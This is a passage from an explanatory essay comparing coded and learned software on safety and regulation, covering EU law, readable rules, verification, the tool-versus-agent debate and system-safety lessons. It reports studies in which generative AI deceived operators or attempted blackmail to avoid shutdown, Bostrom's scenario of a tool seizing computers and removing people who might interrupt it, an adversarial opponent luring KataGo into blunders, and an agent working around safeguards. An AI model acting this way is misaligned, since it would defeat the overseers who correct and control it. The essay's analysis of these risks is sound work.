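The Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software that can connect to another device or a network, whether or not it is AI. The European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) confirms that the Act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability or that a severe incident has affected a product's security, and a full notification within 72 hours, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). A final report is due within 14 days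 of a remedy for a vulnerability, or within a month for an incident. When adopted, the Act set 11 December 2027 as the start date for its main requirements, including secure design and vulnerability handling. Medical devices and cars have their own rules instead.

Most fixed programs that fall outside the AI Act are therefore still subject to other laws, as these examples show.

| Program | AI Act | Product Liability Directive | Cyber Resilience Act |
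|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat with no data connection | Outside | Covers injury and damage to a home | Probably outside |
| Thermostat connected to the internet | Outside | Covers injury and damage to a home | Inside |
| Infusion pump with fixed rules | Probably outside | Covers injury to a patient | Outside, but medical device law applies |
| Medical adviser like MYCIN | Probably inside | Covers injury to a patient | Outside, but medical device law applies |
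| Welfare agency's own formula for averaging incomes | Probably outside | Doesn't cover lost money | Probably outside, because nobody sells it |

The last row is the weakest point. If a European welfare agency used a trained model to decide who had been overpaid, the AI Act would probably treat it as high-risk and require human oversight from December 2027. If the agency instead divided yearly incomes by 26, as Robodebt did, those duties would probably not apply, even if it sent out the same false bills. People who received the bills would have to rely mainly on administrative law and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. That regulation restricts fully automated decisions with legal effects, whether or not they use AI, but a country can authorise such decisions by law if it includes suitable safeguards.

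## Is pre-specified software safer than software that learns?

The EU's AI Act is generally stricter about trained models than about fixed formulas. This makes sense if learned software is more dangerous, and in some ways it is, because people can usually read a coded program's rules and prove things about them. But learned software can also handle cases that no programmer listed, and many of the same accidents happen with both kinds.

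### Reading the rules

Suppose a company replaces the thermostat's three rules with a formula learned from one winter's records. The heater ran for 45 minutes an hour when it was 0 °C outside, 20 minutes at 5 °C, 5 minutes at 10 °C and not at all at 15 °C. If T is the outdoor temperature and m the minutes of heating, a computer can fit the curve

m = 45 − 6T + 0.2T²,

which matches all four records exactly. On a 30 °C summer day, it gives

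45 − 180 + 180 = 45 minutes an hour.

Nobody decided that the formula should heat the house in a heatwave. An engineer could find this mistake by trying a few temperatures, because the formula has only three learned numbers. A large neural network has billions, and she could learn almost nothing about what it would do in a heatwave by reading them.

Some learned rules are readable, though, and reading them can reveal dangerous errors. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described a 1990s project that trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. In random pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, a neural network gave the higher risk to the one who died 86% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler statistical formula. But another method, which produced a list of readable rules, had learned that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk. Patients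 with asthma did die less often in the records, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home could have killed patients with asthma. The researchers rejected the neural network, despite its accuracy, because it might contain similar rules that nobody could find.

Readable code helps only if someone checks it for the right problem. Knight Capital's engineers could have read the Power Peg code at any time in the nine years after they stopped using it, but they didn't catch the danger it posed.

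### Proving properties

Engineers can prove some things about learned software. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of small neural networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. For example, they proved that a network advises a strong right turn if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. Each network had 300 of the simple units that make up neural networks, while a large language model has millions.

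Another obstacle, besides size, is that a proof needs a specification, and people often train a model because they can't write one. Nobody has a formula for what makes a photograph a picture of a cat, so nobody can prove that a program recognises cats. Proving that a general AI system is safe is harder still, since "safe" would need a mathematical definition too.

Engineers can often prove something about the equipment around a learned program rather than about the program itself. For example, an independent interlock on a heater protects a house equally well whether the program controlling the heater is coded or learned.

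### Unfamiliar input

In 2023, Daniel Dauner and colleagues compared pre-specified software with software that learns on the same driving task. They used nuPlan, a simulator built from recordings of real traffic, and ran each program through 1,118 scenes, such as turning left or waiting for a pedestrian. One score out of 100 measured how well the program drove, including whether it avoided collisions and made progress. Another measured how closely the program predicted what the human driver had done.

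| Program | Rules | Driving score | Prediction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM, a formula from 2000 for following the car in front | Hand-coded | 77 | 38 |
| PDM-Closed, which tries out several paths and picks the best | Hand-coded | 92 | 42 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 72 | 64 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 50 | 82 |

The learned programs were better at predicting what people would do, but the coded ones drove better. This was partly because PDM-Closed chose its paths by scoring them on much the same criteria as the test. In 2024, however, a learned program called PLUTO beat PDM-Closed, with some help from hand-written checks on its output.

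These scenes were fairly ordinary. Marcel Hallgarten and colleagues then added rarer ones, including roadworks, crash sites and pedestrians stepping into the road, and found that neither coded nor learned programs could drive through them safely.

When input is unfamiliar, a coded program tends to stop, as the UK's flight plan software did, or apply a rule that doesn't fit. A learned program usually gives a confident answer based on patterns it has picked up. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the pseudonymous AI writer Gwern, explains one reason training data has gaps. Experts avoid the worst mistakes, so records of their work contain few examples of what to do after one. A program trained only on good human games of Go may respond badly to a move so poor that no good player would make it.

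Gwern expects programs that learn by acting and exploring to handle unforeseen situations better, because they run into such situations during training, but they may still miss some. KataGo learned Go mainly by playing against itself, and it plays far better than any human. But Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent that beat it in more than 97% of games by luring it into blunders. Ordinary amateurs could beat this opponent.

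Learned software can also do much better than coded software on cases its designers never considered. A large language model asked about cholera will normally recommend fluids, which MYCIN's rules left out, because the texts it was trained on include that advice.

### Unlisted routes to a goal

Hand-coded programs that search, like the heating planner that overheated a bedroom at night, can find plans their programmers never imagined, but they can combine only actions that somebody listed. Learning can produce strategies that are much harder to list. Gwern gives the example of YouTube, which replaced a program that predicted the next video a user would watch with one that learned from the longer-term results of its recommendations. Nobody had to write down how a series of videos can change a person's tastes. In a 2019 talk, the lead researcher called the new program YouTube's largest improvement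 from a single launch in two years, and said it could lead users "toward a different state" instead of offering them familiar videos.

General models have a wider range of strategies than narrow software. Marcus (2025), in *Stop Deploying General-Purpose AI Models For Everything*, cites studies in which generative AI deceived its operators or tried to blackmail someone when its own survival was threatened. A thermostat cannot do anything similar. This is the clearest safety advantage of narrow, fixed software, and it comes from having few outputs and little ability to plan. Software can have rules written by a person and still lack this advantage.

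### Tools instead of agents

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed keeping that advantage in much more capable systems. He was criticising the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked on the risks of advanced AI. Part of his critique, reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, takes Google Maps as its model. The program scores possible routes and shows the best one, and the driver can take it or ask for another. Karnofsky called this a tool and contrasted it with an agent:

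- **Tool:** calculate which action would score best on some measure, then explain the result and the alternatives to the user.
- **Agent:** calculate which action would score best, then carry it out.

A tool and an agent both calculate an action, but the tool only displays it, while the agent carries it out. Karnofsky thought that even artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most of the intellectual work people do, might run as a tool. In his view, it could misunderstand a question but would have no reason to trick the person asking. He also thought people should picture AGI as a tool by default, because nearly all existing software worked this way or could easily be made to.

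Yudkowsky replied a month later. According to LessWrong's *Tool AI*, he argued that tools pose similar problems of safety and specification. One of the main difficulties was explaining the program's output to users. The full reason for a chess program's move may be a tree of billions of positions, and a doctor cannot tell from a DNA sequence whether it will produce a protein that cures cancer. If designers make the program favour plans that users find clear or convincing, it will start selecting words for their effect on people, which is close to acting on those people.

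He also denied that most software makes suggestions. A car's computer, for example, adjusts the fuel mixture without the driver's approval. Past software accidents support him here, since MCAS moved the stabiliser and Knight's program sent its orders without anyone's approval.

Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents still matters, but a tool's safety depends largely on how well its users can check its output. The computers that reported Soviet missiles in 1980 were tools, and the officers reading their displays could reject the warnings. Panama's radiotherapy planning program was also a tool. It only calculated treatment times, which people then followed.

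The philosopher Nick Bostrom warned in *Superintelligence* (2014), in passages that Gwern quotes, that a powerful software tool could behave like an agent even though nobody designed it as one. This could happen if a programmer gave the tool only a test for success and left it to search for a solution. A sophisticated enough search may also plan how to search, and that plan could begin with getting more computers and removing anyone who might interrupt. In that case, Bostrom thought it would be better to build an agent deliberately, so that programmers could more easily see what criteria it was following.

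This danger arises only if a program can act on its plans or persuade someone else to. A chess program, for example, won't buy a computer no matter how long it searches for a move. Bostrom's argument therefore gives little reason to worry about today's route planners, but considerable reason to worry about a general system with internet access.

Gwern adds an economic argument. If a person accounts for a fraction q of the time a decision takes, then speeding up the rest without limit makes the whole process at most

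1/q

times as fast. When approval takes half the time, even an instantaneous program can only double the speed. A trading firm that keeps people in the loop will lose to one that doesn't, and Gwern finds Knight's losses unsurprising for that reason. Companies now sell AI systems that act as agents, so he was probably right about which kind people would want.

### Comprehensive AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed comprehensive AI services as an alternative to a single general agent. People would have many systems that each do a bounded task, including developing new services. Together, these systems could eventually do everything a general agent could.

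Drexler's example is translation. A translation system takes in a text, produces a translation, and the task is over. It might need to know a great deal about chemistry, history and psychology to do this well, but it does not need a plan for the world's future. Training that rewards both quality and efficiency would push it to use its computing power only for translating.

Drexler also separates developing a system from using it. Developers train a service, stop the training and test the result, which stays the same until they replace it. This makes it like the checkers program with learning switched off. As with coded software, failure-free hours can show how often such a service fails. But its rules may still be unreadable, so Drexler relies on limiting what each part receives, how much computing it can use and what it can send to other parts.

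Drexler disagrees with Gwern about competition. He accepts that companies and armies will hand over fast, tactical decisions to AI, but thinks they have little reason to hand over strategic ones, where speed matters less and people can evaluate advice. He also expects AI services to bring risks, since criminals could use them and they could make dangerous agents easier to build. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* reports that Drexler assumes somebody will build a self-improving general agent eventually. He hopes that by then people will have powerful services to protect them from it.

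### Current advocates of narrow systems

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that humanity should build other kinds of AI instead of AGI or superintelligence. The essay's website recommends narrow systems and passive "oracles" that answer questions. Developers could combine these with traditional software so that people can follow how the parts work together. Some parts might still be black boxes, but no single one would be close to AGI.

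Marcus recommends specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, and Waymo's driverless cars. He argues that they won't deceive or blackmail anyone because they operate within much narrower limits.

Computer scientists have argued for specialisation on other grounds. New Savanna's *The intelligent AI-based instruments of the future* (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper by Judah Goldfeder, Yann LeCun and two colleagues, who consider AGI a flawed concept for describing the future of AI. They want specialised systems that adapt, which is nearly the opposite of fixed code.

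Most of the other systems these advocates recommend are learned too. AlphaFold learned from known protein structures, and driverless cars rely on software that has learned to recognise what is around them, so arguments about fixed code can't show that these systems are safe. AlphaFold is fairly safe because its output is a description of a molecule, and somebody would have to make the molecule before it could hurt anyone. A car's output is steering and braking, so its software can be narrow and still be dangerous without deceiving anyone. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona.

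### Narrow use and narrow insides

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares object to one version of the narrow approach, which is to use a powerful AI only to persuade politicians to ban dangerous AI. They discuss it in *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Although such a system would only talk, to persuade almost anybody it would need to predict how people think and steer them towards an unlikely result, and it could apply the same abilities to other goals. They compare this to training an AI to drive red cars, where nobody should be surprised if it can also drive blue ones.

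It is easier to check what coded software can do than what a learned system can do. Someone who reads a thermostat's program can see that it only controls temperature. A company that restricts a learned system to one job can see what the system is for, but not everything it can do. For example, the Claude model that proved security properties of software libraries had a narrow job but general abilities.

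The supplement's argument is strongest for tasks that need broad understanding. It doesn't show that every learned system is general internally, and it describes Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, as narrow. According to the supplement, Deep Blue did little for the economy while ChatGPT changed people's expectations because ChatGPT is more general. The supplement also raises the question of how a system that only proves theorems could stop somebody else from building a dangerous AI. That is a good objection to a plan for saving the world with narrow software, but it doesn't apply to a hospital that needs software to read X-rays.

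### Lessons from ordinary accidents

Researchers in system safety think the similarities between coded and learned software matter more than the differences. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) applies seven of Leveson's lessons to AI, including those on reliability and operator error. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that high scores on tests of accuracy, fairness or "alignment" describe a component and can't establish that the system around it is safe.

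The strongest support for this view comes from accidents in which a learned system did what its developers trained it to do. Kroll and colleagues describe a model that American health services used to choose patients for extra care. Its developers wanted to find the sickest patients, so they trained it to predict costs, assuming that sicker people cost more. But less was spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same conditions, so the model underestimated Black patients' needs. The model satisfied S in the relation W, S ⊢ R, but the assumption in W was false, as with the Airbus at Warsaw.

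The Uber crash also resembles earlier accidents. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone. The official investigators named her inattention as the probable cause. Dobbe reports that they also blamed Uber for assessing risk poorly, supervising its drivers weakly, and doing too little about their tendency to relax when the automation seemed to work.

Learning can make an unfair rule harder to challenge, even when the harm is much the same. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal resembled Robodebt. The authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, and some lost their homes. The tax office had used a risk classification system to help choose whom to investigate. With Robodebt, a critic could read the division the system used and show why it was wrong. In a separate case in 2020, a Dutch court struck down the law behind SyRI, another system for predicting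 fraud, partly because the law gave no information on which facts could justify treating someone as a higher risk.

The analogy is weaker for repairs. Engineers corrected the next Mars lander with one line of code. To correct a learned model, they usually have to train it again, which changes many numbers at once and may alter its behaviour elsewhere. They then have to repeat their tests. *Resources for Chapter 2* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* warns more generally that AI violates assumptions people usually make about their inventions.

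It is also weaker for systems that plan. The hazard analysis of the infusion pump began with a short list of commands, such as "run the motor", but an agent that can write and run its own programs has no such short list. Unlike a pump, it may also look for a way around a safeguard that blocks its goal. Security engineers are used to opponents who adapt, but most of the lessons of system safety came from accidents that didn't involve one. Dobbe concedes that it would be naive to think system safety methods transfer straightforwardly to AI, because AI is so flexible and can fail in so many ways.

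Kroll and colleagues go further and reject the idea of risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself. They argue that such fears distract people from the real systems in which harm arises. As evidence that AI is no exception, they point to the engineers who keep large internet services running. These teams agree in advance how much failure to accept. A service that must be available 99.9% of the time can be down for

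30 × 24 × 60 × 0.001 ≈ 43 minutes

in a 30-day month. If it exceeds that, the company delays new features, provided its managers keep to the agreement. The example shows that organisations can manage complicated, changing software, but Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of work tolerates some failure, whereas safety aims to prevent certain losses altogether. It also says little about software that deceives its operators. Their argument is persuasive for the health model and the Uber car, but much less so for general agents.

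### Noticing an exception

When an organisation replaces a person with a fixed formula, it may lose the only part of the system that could notice an unusual case. Flexible systems can reduce this danger. Kroll and colleagues describe how professionals have to "repair" rigid tools by filling the gap between the tools' rules and their own judgement, often without the information they need. If the organisation removes these professionals, nobody can make those repairs.

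Suppose an office handles 10,000 claims, of which 1% are exceptions that its rules don't cover. A coded program gets every ordinary claim right and every exception wrong, so it makes 100 mistakes. A flexible system, which could be a person or a learned model, gets 0.5% of the ordinary claims wrong but recognises 80% of the exceptions. It makes

9,900 × 0.005 + 100 × 0.2 ≈ 70 mistakes.

If only 0.2% of the claims are exceptions, the coded program makes 20 mistakes and the flexible system makes about 54. With these error rates, the flexible system is more accurate once exceptions exceed about 0.6% of claims.

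The coded program's mistakes are easier to correct than the flexible system's, which may have nothing in common. The coded program's mistakes follow from the same rules, so an office that finds one can look for the others. But the office has to find the first one, and a claimant who can't reach anyone who can make an exception may have to go to court.
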